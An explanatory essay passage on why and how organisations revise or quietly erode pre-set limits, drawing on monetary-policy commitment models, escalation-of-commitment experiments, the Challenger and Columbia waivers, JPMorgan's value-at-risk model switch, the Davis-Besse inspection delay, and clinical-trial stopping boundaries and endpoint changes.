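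Philosophers disagree about what a rational person would do. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think you should drink, because people who carry out such plans end up richer than people who don't. Bratman thinks this goes too far, since by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly. Holton agrees that anyone who reconsiders should revise, but points out that in a world full of such offers, parents would sensibly raise their children not to reconsider. He thinks something similar already happens with promises. People who have led others to rely on them are expected to do what they promised without reconsidering, unless something far more important comes up.

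*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem in public policy, using the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never protect houses there, they wouldn't build any. They build because they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent, but people would invent less if they expected the government to do that.

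A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. The government in Kydland and Prescott's examples considers the whole future at every step, so they stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. The inconsistency arises because people make earlier decisions based on the policy they expect later. When the government comes to act, those decisions have already been made, so it no longer takes into account how its policy influenced them.

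Their main example is inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive constant. Inflation lowers unemployment only if it takes people by surprise. To put invented numbers on this, let λ be 1, and let the government want unemployment to be 2 points below the natural rate. Measure its loss as inflation squared plus the square of the gap between actual and desired unemployment. With zero inflation that everyone expects, the loss is 0 + 2² = 4. The government could then spring 1% inflation on the public and cut its loss to 1 + 1 = 2. Since people see this coming, they raise their expectations until the government has no wish to surprise them further, which happens at 2%. Unemployment is back at the natural rate, inflation is 2%, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice what it would have been under a rule of zero inflation that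 the government could not break.

### A rule that can be broken at a price

An unbreakable rule is a bad idea if something terrible can happen that nobody planned for. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of a compromise, in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker. Dismissal would also harm the government, so it would use this power only in an extreme crisis. The banker knows this, and so holds inflation down in ordinary times but gives way to the government in such a crisis to avoid dismissal.

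A simpler version, without the banker, fits the numbers above. In one year out of ten, a slump adds 8 points to unemployment after people have formed their expectations. The government has a rule of zero inflation, and overriding it adds c to the government's loss.

Let m be the gap between actual and desired unemployment if the government keeps inflation at zero. Then m is 2, plus expected inflation, plus 8 in a slump. Following the rule gives a loss of m². If the government overrides the rule, the best it can do is to set inflation at m/2, which halves the gap and gives a loss of (m/2)² + (m/2)² = m²/2. Overriding therefore saves m²/2, and the government will do it whenever

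m²/2 > c

The table shows three possible costs. The average loss includes the cost of any overrides.

| Cost of overriding | When the government overrides | Expected inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | 2.8% | 19.6 |
| 12 | Only in a slump | 0.5% | 12.5 |
| 60 | Never | 0% | 13.6 |

If the penalty for overriding the rule is 1, the government overrides it even in ordinary years. People expect this, so the country gets inflation every year without lower unemployment. If the penalty is 60, the government keeps to the rule even in a slump. A penalty of 12 works better than either because the government then overrides the rule only in a slump, when the benefit is about 55, compared with about 3 in an ordinary year.

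A cost of 5 works as well, but only if people trust the rule. If they expect the government to break it every year, their expectations raise m in ordinary years until an override saves 11.5. The government then breaks the rule every year, and the average loss is 23.6.

Lohmann later argued that much of the penalty for overriding a limit consists of audience costs, meaning the punishment that observers are expected to inflict. She criticised one group of scholars for in effect treating the political penalty for overriding a monetary institution as infinite, and another for treating it as zero. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others don't matter to anyone. An override that nobody notices therefore carries almost no penalty. If the council announces that it is waiving the 5% rule, observers will punish it, perhaps at the next election or the next time it asks sceptics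 to trust a pilot. If it quietly changes how it counts errors, its case belongs in the first row of the table.

A heavy penalty for revising a rule may discourage people from adopting one in the first place, a drawback the table doesn't include. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the penalty for going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one. Punishing every revision harshly may therefore lead to vaguer rules, which bears on the dispute over Anthropic's commitment to pause AI development.

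Organisations can reduce the need for overrides by writing foreseeable exceptions into the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. The council could have written "5%, or the clerks' own error rate if that is higher". Only unforeseen events would then call for an override, and the model is least realistic about these because it assumes that everyone can recognise a slump. A council that wants to keep its software has an interest in calling its situation an emergency.

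### Do advance limits make people stop?

All of this assumes that people are tempted to carry on with failing projects, and that a limit would help. The classic evidence for the first assumption is an experiment that Barry Staw reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, and asked how much of a further $20 million it should get. On average, students who had made a bad choice gave it $13.07 million, those who had inherited a bad choice gave it $9.43 million, and those whose own choice had gone well gave it $9.18 million.

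The extra $3.6 million seems to come from responsibility for the failure, since both groups with a failing division received the same bad news. Other studies have not always found this effect. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek ran seven comparisons with 365 people and found little sign of it. Three of the comparisons replicated an earlier study, and four tested the idea in advertising and product design. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues of more than three decades of research, found support for several explanations of escalation, along with results that contradicted existing theories. It is safer to say that people often escalate, especially when they have to justify themselves, than that they reliably do.

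Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested ways to reduce spending on a failing choice. Students playing managers at a brewer backed one of two products, learned that it had performed poorly, and then divided a new marketing budget between the two. They put less into the failing product if they had earlier set minimum targets below which they would change course. It also helped to tell them that they would be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome, or to make failure less threatening to them.

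These participants were students using imaginary money. In experiments with senior executives, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that a new decision-maker helped, and that a stopping rule fixed before the launch also made executives more willing to withdraw a failing product. The executives' situation was closer to the council's, but they were still working from a case study and had no real product, staff or reputation to lose.

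Chip Heath's *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) found the opposite failure. Participants set mental budgets for a project and tended to quit once these ran out, even if spending a little more would have paid for itself. For instance, a driver who has budgeted £500 for repairs may refuse to spend another £100 that would get a £2,000 car back on the road. On Heath's account, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track their spending.

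The results are compatible if a limit's effect depends on what it measures. A spending cap is easy to track, but it can stop a good project as readily as a bad one, because the amount already spent is a poor guide to what the next pound will buy. Simonson and Staw's minimum targets measured whether the product was succeeding. The council's 5% limit is of the same kind, which is a point in its favour. Even so, these experiments mostly measure whether people stop, and stopping more often is an improvement only if they were carrying on too long.

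### Telling a good reason from a convenient one

Holton's proviso about rationalisation gives a reason to ask whether the case for a change would have come up without the unwelcome result. The clerks' 9% error rate comes from old files and would be the same whatever the audit had found, but nobody opened those files until the software failed. If the software had passed at 4%, would anyone have checked whether the clerks' error rate was only 1%, and tightened the threshold if it was? If not, the council is only looking for facts that could save the pilot. The clerks' error rate may still be a good reason for the change, since claimants would be worse off with the clerks. In that case, the council should tell the public what prompted the search and look equally hard for facts that count against the software.

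Another test is whether the people who agreed to the rule would have accepted the reason before anyone knew the result. The sceptical councillor would probably have accepted that a 5% limit makes no sense if the clerks do worse than that, but she would not have accepted "unless we have already spent a lot". The supplier's promised update is less clear-cut. Waiting four weeks for a fix that is nearly ready may be reasonable in month six, but Kydland and Prescott's argument explains why it is a bad policy. If the council had said at the start that it would accept such promises, the supplier would have had less reason to fix the errors before the audit. A reason to revise has to be one that would still be acceptable if everyone had known about it in advance, including the people whose behaviour the rule was supposed to influence.

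The officials who want the pilot to continue are badly placed to answer either question honestly. Staw's students put the most money into a failure when they were responsible for it. Outsiders have less to defend, though they can have interests too and usually know less about the work. They can also judge the reason for revising the limit without seeing the result. The council could give its old files to auditors from another authority, tell them that the clerks got 9% of claims wrong but not that the software got 6.5% wrong, and ask what the threshold should be. If they answer 8%, the pilot can continue, but if they answer 5%, on the grounds that a council shouldn't spend public money on software only slightly better than its clerks, the pilot has to end.

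## How does a limit move while its wording stays the same?

So far the council has argued about whether to change its 5% rule. It could also leave the rule as worded in the published notice and keep the pilot running anyway. To do this, it could repeatedly give the software another month, file the wrong decisions under a heading that the rule doesn't cover, change how it counts them, or put off the audit.

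All four have happened in organisations with far more elaborate rules than a council's, and official inquiries later worked out how.

### Six waivers in a row

The space shuttle took off with a solid-fuel rocket booster on either side. The contractor, Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings, with the second ring in each pair as a backup. Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

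At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, a 1980 letter made any open problem with a part this critical a "launch constraint" until engineers had fixed it or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that the first ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, though the engineers had used a model to calculate a maximum of 0.090, and had then damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July and then waived it for every flight that followed.

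The table follows the flight history that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published in 1986.

| Flight | Launch | Constraint | What engineers found on the O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Waived | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Waived | Erosion in two places on a nozzle ring |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | Waived | No damage |
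| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Waived | Erosion of a nozzle ring, and hot gas past the first ring in two joints between segments |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Waived | Erosion in both nozzles, and hot gas past one ring |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Waived | Erosion of a nozzle ring and of a ring between segments |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | No waiver on record | A joint failed and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard |

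Mulloy had a technical reason for the waivers. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in the joint could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. At 200 pounds the air would always blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, so Mulloy concluded that the first ring in later nozzles would at least be able to seal. But the air also left holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. When technicians raised the nozzle test from 50 to 100 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%, and at 200 pounds it was 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission that they knew the test could do this.

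The word "constraint" stayed in use, but its consequence changed. Under the 1980 letter, an unsolved problem stopped the launch. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the readiness review before each flight and showing that it was still within past experience. It was as if the council's "will end the pilot" had come to mean "will review the pilot".

NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but that level apparently never learned of the one on the joint. The commission could not find the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for any readiness review. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, the NASA official who headed the final review, had not known about either. John Young, the chief astronaut, later called the joint "the secret seal". Thiokol's witnesses said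 they were unaware of a formal constraint, although their company's letters cited the number of the problem report that contained it.

The constraint then disappeared from the tracking system too. In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering reportedly wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the team still looking for a fix, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close this one. When the commission's chairman asked why he would close it then, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused the request, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem as closed anyway on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. The quality officer who normally reminded managers of open problems therefore had nothing to raise.

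None of this was visible to the public, but someone with access to Marshall's problem reports could have counted six waivers in six months.

### Giving the event a milder name

NASA's specification for the shuttle's external fuel tank prohibited debris from its critical part, except for material that normally wore away in the heat of ascent. The designers took this seriously because the tiles that protected the shuttle during re-entry were fragile. NASA required them to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a small coin dropped from nine inches. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300, and debris hit the shuttle on every later flight. Much of it was insulating foam from the tank.

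NASA kept the requirement for 22 years without ever meeting it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers changed how they classified each strike. At first they declared large foam losses "in-flight anomalies", which had to be solved or proved harmless before the next launch. But managers began to accept less as a solution. After a large piece came off in 1983, they closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, and the closing documents did not address why the foam had come off.

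In 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off. One NASA office closed its file two days before the next launch by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". Another closed its own file by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. These claims differ because accepting a risk means admitting that there is one. Over the next decade NASA staff came to use the two labels almost interchangeably, and the board concluded that this made it unclear when managers would allow more risk.

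In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long tore the insulation on one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, which the programme's rules required readiness reviews to discuss. The programme's managers instead assigned the tank project an "action", which reviews didn't have to discuss. The project was to find the cause and report back by 5 December, after the next launch, which the managers had scheduled for 10 November. The deadline later slipped past the following flight, Columbia's, and the documents for Columbia's readiness review don't mention the October strike. On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

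The managers had documented reasons. At the review on 31 October, the head of the tank project said that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced people had applied it, and that the chance of losing some had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99%. It got this figure by counting the matching piece on the other side of the tank, which had never come off, leaving out three early losses, and treating flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. The board counted seven losses in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. NASA had missed two of the seven until the board told it to check its own photographs.

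The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noticed that the milder name also affected what went into NASA's databases. A foam strike was entered in the main problem database only if managers had declared it an anomaly. By refusing to call the October strike an anomaly, they also kept it out of the data that somebody might have used to argue with them.

Waivers had also accumulated. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers, usually because NASA couldn't redesign or replace the part. More than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that *Florida Today* found a lower total of 1,672 waivers on critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger flew.

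In 1999 an outside review team set up by NASA warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk, and that its system for tracking waivers had flaws. Anyone with both the tank specification and the tile damage counts could have seen that the two had never matched.

### Replacing the instrument

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. They worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. The bet lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

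One limit that should have restrained the traders used value-at-risk, a model's estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If JPMorgan's value-at-risk was $100 million, the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. The limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In January 2012 the London trades pushed the bank's value-at-risk over that limit for four days in a row, and the bank raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

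The investment office then switched to a new model. Its value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the traders still held the same positions. Because the bank did not lower the limit to suit the new model, the traders had room for about twice as much risk as before, and they used that room to take more.

JPMorgan had begun developing the new model before the January breach, because the investment office thought the old one overstated its risk. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and the bank's investigators later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, an error that by itself halves the result. The bank went back to the old model in May.

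According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, approval for the bank's new ways of measuring risk went all the way up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In the first four months of 2012, the investment office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and the bank sent its regulator reports that recorded hundreds of breaches. The regulator's officials told senators that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one of them agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

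Investors had much less information. In April the bank published a first-quarter average value-at-risk of $67 million for the investment office, without mentioning the new model. In May it corrected the figure to $129 million. A careful reader who compared the April results with earlier ones would have concluded that the office's risk was steady.

If the bank had run both models on the same portfolio on the same day and published both results, everyone would have seen that $66 million under the new model was $132 million under the old one. The bank could then have halved the limit or explained why it shouldn't. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk.

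### Putting off the inspection

A limit can't stop anything until somebody checks whether it has been reached. The licence of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio did not allow it to run with any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the hot, pressurised cooling water. In 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their own nozzles by 31 December.

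FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. They reasoned that a few more weeks would add little risk, and the company promised extra precautions. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressure.

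The hole had been growing for years before the delay, which kept the reactor running in that condition for almost seven more weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a desire to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. Company staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

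Of the four changes, the delay to the inspection was the easiest for outsiders to notice, because the NRC had published the December date. But they could tell only that the inspection was late. The licence condition still banned every leak, and without an inspection nobody could say that the plant had broken it.

### Did the managers know?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the common view that they had broken them to keep to a timetable. She argued that the danger had come to look normal, and called this the normalisation of deviance.

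The limit moves in small steps, and at no step does anyone think they are breaking a rule. A part is damaged in a way that its designers ruled out. Engineers study the damage and conclude that the part can tolerate it with some margin. The shuttle flies and comes back. The next time the same damage appears, it is within past experience and needs no new argument. When worse damage appears, people compare it with the last flight instead of the original design.

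The O-ring figures fit this account well. The designers expected no erosion. After several rings had burned, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. A later test raised the amount a ring could lose and still seal to 0.125 inches. Mulloy then told the Presidential Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, comparing 0.125 with the worst erosion yet seen in that kind of joint instead of the calculated maximum. A member of the commission suggested to him that the standard for flying had gone up as the damage went up. Mulloy agreed that it had for the nozzle ring that never sealed.

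Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, explains why nobody higher up interrupted the process. Information can be lost without anyone hiding it when each level of an organisation shortens what it passes to the next. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis of the O-rings to a review at Marshall, with a warning that low temperatures made hot gas more likely to get past them. When the matter reached NASA headquarters nine days later, the 18 pages had been reduced to a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

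Many people find this account too kind. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Presidential Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Some people at Thiokol certainly knew. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that if a joint between segments failed the way the nozzle had, people could die. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" and came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors.

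There is also evidence of schedule pressure. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived its requirement for a working backup in these joints. Two NASA officials indicated in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was determined to launch a section of the space station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but workers said there was, and the board agreed with them.

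Whether people had come to see the damage as normal or were knowingly taking a risk seems to depend on the person. Boisjoly and Ebeling had not come to see it as normal. The headquarters officials who approved Challenger's launch mostly didn't know enough to be taking a deliberate risk. Mulloy is harder to judge. He knew about the erosion and every waiver, and he did not make sure that his superiors knew. But he also imposed a launch constraint, which a manager who wanted to bury the problem would probably not have done. The case for knowing risk-taking is stronger at Davis-Besse, where employees misled the regulator, and at JPMorgan, where, according to Mother Jones, managers pressured traders to understate their losses by some $660 million.

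Schedule pressure and normalisation can also combine. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Presidential Commission, thought that engineers often couldn't meet the launch schedule under the original safety criteria, so people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", to certify flights in time. They wanted a reason to fly because of the schedule, and they used the previous safe landings as that reason.

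The two explanations call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knows they are breaking a limit, but it has little effect on someone who believes the limit still holds. That person needs a check from somebody who has not spent years getting used to the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which grants few waivers. Its project managers can relax a requirement only if two other bodies agree: one with final authority over technical requirements and one that checks compliance. At Marshall, by contrast, the same person, Mulloy, imposed the constraint, judged each flight against it and signed the waivers.

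### Reading the record as a series

In the shuttle and JPMorgan cases, most of the evidence was already in the files. Marshall's problem reports recorded the launch constraint, NASA's database held more than 3,000 waivers, and the regulator had the bank's breach reports. But people consulted these records one decision at a time. Someone signing a waiver has to decide whether this flight is safe enough, and the sixth waiver can look as reasonable as the first, especially if its author copies the reasons from the fifth. A person will ask whether the constraint still has any effect only after reading all six together.

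Keeping more records doesn't solve this by itself. Only the most expert users could use the waiver section of NASA's database, and when three out of four critical items on a list have a waiver, a reader can't tell which to examine first. After the accident, NASA cleared out waivers that were no longer needed. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* that the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on real problems.

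A reader also needs to see the cases in which nothing went wrong. On the night before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers and engineers discussed whether cold damaged the O-rings. They looked at the flights that had come back with damage, found that their temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. Three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above had damage, as did all four at 63 or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees. NASA and Thiokol had the data for this comparison before the launch but had not made it.

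## Who may override a stopping boundary once a clinical trial is running?

Large clinical trials divide the jobs that Mulloy combined at NASA. A committee of outsiders sees how the treatments compare and advises whether to stop. The sponsor, usually the company or agency that started the trial, makes the final decision but normally doesn't see the comparison while the trial is running. The committee can advise against following a stopping boundary, and the sponsor can reject its advice.

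### Who sees the results

In 1967 an advisory group told the US National Heart Institute that somebody had to watch a trial's results to protect the patients. The group proposed a separate committee because people closely involved in the trial could not be expected to do this objectively. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the modern version of this committee and will replace the FDA's 2006 guidance. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

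The members are mostly doctors, with at least one statistician. The sponsor often appoints them, but they should have no financial tie to it apart from their fee. The FDA also advises against choosing people known to hold strong views about the treatment.

The committee works under a charter, which its members should agree on before the first interim analysis and preferably before the first patient enrols. The charter covers when the committee meets, who may attend, what data it will see, what it can recommend, and the statistical criteria for stopping early.

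Committee meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor's staff and the investigators can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The FDA treats any results split by group as unblinded, so they aren't safe to share even if the groups are labeled only A and B.

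After the meeting, the committee sends the sponsor a written report. If the committee wants no changes, the report may be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session. After the trial ends, the FDA may ask for these minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

A decision made during a trial can reveal the interim results. For example, if the plan sets the trial's new size by a formula based on the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. In its draft guideline on adaptive trials, ICH therefore suggests putting the details in a confidential appendix to the charter. The rule is then fixed in writing and regulators can check it later, but the public can't read it while the trial is running.

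A sponsor who hasn't seen the results is also freer to change the plan. If another trial reports an unexpected side effect, the sponsor can respond without anyone suspecting that it is trying to rescue a bad result.

### Why boundaries are usually guidelines

A stopping boundary normally applies to one outcome, but the committee has to consider everything that happens to the patients. A drug may cross its boundary for preventing heart attacks while a worrying number of patients develop liver problems. Before a trial stops for benefit, the FDA wants the committee and sponsor to consider whether they know enough about the drug's safety and how long the benefit lasts. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials also lets committees depart from the planned algorithm, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*.

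If a drug crosses its efficacy boundary and the trial continues, the false-positive rate does not rise, because the plan had already allowed for a success at that look. But patients in the control group go without a treatment that probably works. Declaring success and stopping the trial before the drug crosses the boundary does raise the false-positive rate, as unplanned looks do.

Ignoring a futility boundary can raise the false-positive rate too, but only if the statisticians relied on the boundary when they set the threshold for success.

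Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, halfway through, and stops for futility if z is below 1.0. If it continues, it succeeds if z is above 1.96 at the end. Without the futility rule, a useless drug would succeed 2.5% of the time. Following the rule reduces this to about 2.0%, because it stops some trials that would have succeeded by chance. The sponsor can keep the threshold at 1.96 and accept the lower rate, which makes the futility boundary non-binding. The false-positive rate is then at most 2.5%, even if the committee always ignores the boundary.

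The sponsor could instead lower the final threshold to about 1.85, which brings the false positive rate back up to 2.5% and makes it easier for a good drug to succeed. This makes the boundary binding, because if the committee ignores it and lets weak trials continue, a useless drug will succeed about 3.2% of the time.

ICH generally recommends non-binding futility boundaries, since the decision whether to stop may depend on safety or on outcomes that the boundary doesn't cover. Statisticians at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge asked ICH to also have sponsors estimate, before the trial starts, what would happen if people departed from the planned rules.

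Boundaries for harm usually require less evidence than boundaries for benefit, because the drug may be injuring patients. Repeated looks at the data can produce false alarms about harm too, so the committee must judge whether the possible benefit justifies continuing the trial.

### How much does stopping early exaggerate a benefit?

One reason to continue a trial past an efficacy boundary is to estimate the benefit more accurately, since stopping early tends to inflate the estimate. Doctors need to know how large the benefit is to weigh it against the drug's side effects.

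In 2005 Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* reports that these trials had recruited on average 63% of their planned patients, and that half had recorded 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, across both groups. The median trial found that treatment cut the risk by 47%, which is more than most treatments achieve. Trials with fewer events tended to report larger effects.

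A trial of an unusually good drug is more likely to stop early, so a large effect in a stopped trial doesn't prove exaggeration. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues therefore compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials on the same questions that had not. The relative risk in the stopped trials averaged 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials of a drug showed a 20% cut in deaths, the stopped ones would typically show about 43%. The large differences occurred in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events.

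Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected to this kind of comparison. One difficulty is that the finished trials are biased too. Suppose many teams test the same effective drug, each in a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect and one interim analysis halfway through, using an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. About 21% of the trials will stop early and overestimate the effect by an average of 70%. The rest will underestimate it by an average of 9%, because the trials with the most favorable early results have stopped. Comparing the stopped trials with the finished ones will therefore put the exaggeration at 87%. Averaging all the trials, weighted by size, gives the correct effect, so a reviewer who excludes the stopped trials will underestimate it.

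Accounting for this objection lowers the estimated bias, but most of it remains, at least in small trials. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* avoids the problem by simulating trials in which the true effect is known. Simulated trials typical of those that stop early overestimated the relative risk reduction by 14.9 percentage points on average, so a true reduction of 20% would look like about 35%. In large trials that stopped early, the average overestimate was 2.3 points. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of the typical stopped trials. Stopping at an efficacy boundary is therefore fairly reliable evidence that a treatment helps, but a small trial that stops there gives a poor estimate of the size of the benefit.

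### Changing what the trial measures

Investigators sometimes want to change a trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome used to judge the treatment. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, argues that such a change can be sound if it doesn't depend on the trial's own results. To assess this, Evans asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim data on the endpoint, and, most importantly, who is making the decision.

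By this test, the data monitoring committee may be the wrong body to choose a new endpoint, because it has seen the results. Sponsors and investigators may be unsuitable too. A doctor who watches patients improve can form an impression of the drug without a formal analysis, especially if they know who is taking it. Evans suggests an outside panel that has seen nothing from the trial. The FDA's 2024 draft also keeps a monitoring committee that has seen unblinded data out of redesigning the trial, but leaves it to the sponsor or the trial's steering committee to propose changes prompted by outside evidence.

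In CAPRICORN, a trial of the drug carvedilol in heart-attack patients, the steering committee changed the primary endpoints without knowing the results. The original primary endpoint was death from any cause, but the monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying overall than expected, which left the trial too small to detect a difference. The steering committee then added a second primary endpoint, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how the steering committee divided the 5% error allowance, giving 4.5% to the new endpoint and leaving 0.5% for death from any cause.

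When the trial ended, 12% of the carvedilol group and 15% of the placebo group had died (p = 0.03). This would have been a success under the original plan, but the p-value was above the new threshold of 0.005, and the added endpoint showed no significant difference. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, reprints the investigators' account of the change as a good example. In it, they described the analysis as masked and gave the reason for the new endpoint.

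A leukaemia trial in the same review changed its primary endpoint from complete remission to survival without the disease getting worse. The investigators explained that the response rate was significantly lower in the group taking chlorambucil, one of the two drugs. They could have known this only from results split by group, so their reason fails Evans's test. Readers can at least see the problem because the investigators published their reason.

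Investigators sometimes have a good justification for a late change that outsiders can't check at the time. In January 2018, eleven months before the expected end of the seven-year ISCHEMIA heart trial, its public registry entry changed. The primary endpoint, which had been cardiovascular death or a heart attack, now also included three other events, such as hospital admission for heart failure. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* reports that the registry published the full 2012 protocol only the following month. A clause in it allowed an independent panel to change the endpoint or extend the trial if events across both groups were rarer than expected. The article favors an extension, which would have kept the original question. The clause answers the charge that the investigators invented an excuse late in the trial, but it would have been more convincing if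 the public could have read it before the endpoint changed.

Evans recommends that investigators amend the protocol, update the registry and revise the analysis plan. The published article should then describe what changed and why, who made the decision, and whether they had seen unblinded data. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* presents a statistical method for changing endpoints between interim analyses. The method assumes that nothing in the trial's data influenced the decision to change. Readers can't check that assumption from the formula, so they have to rely on records of who saw which data.

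### Aducanumab

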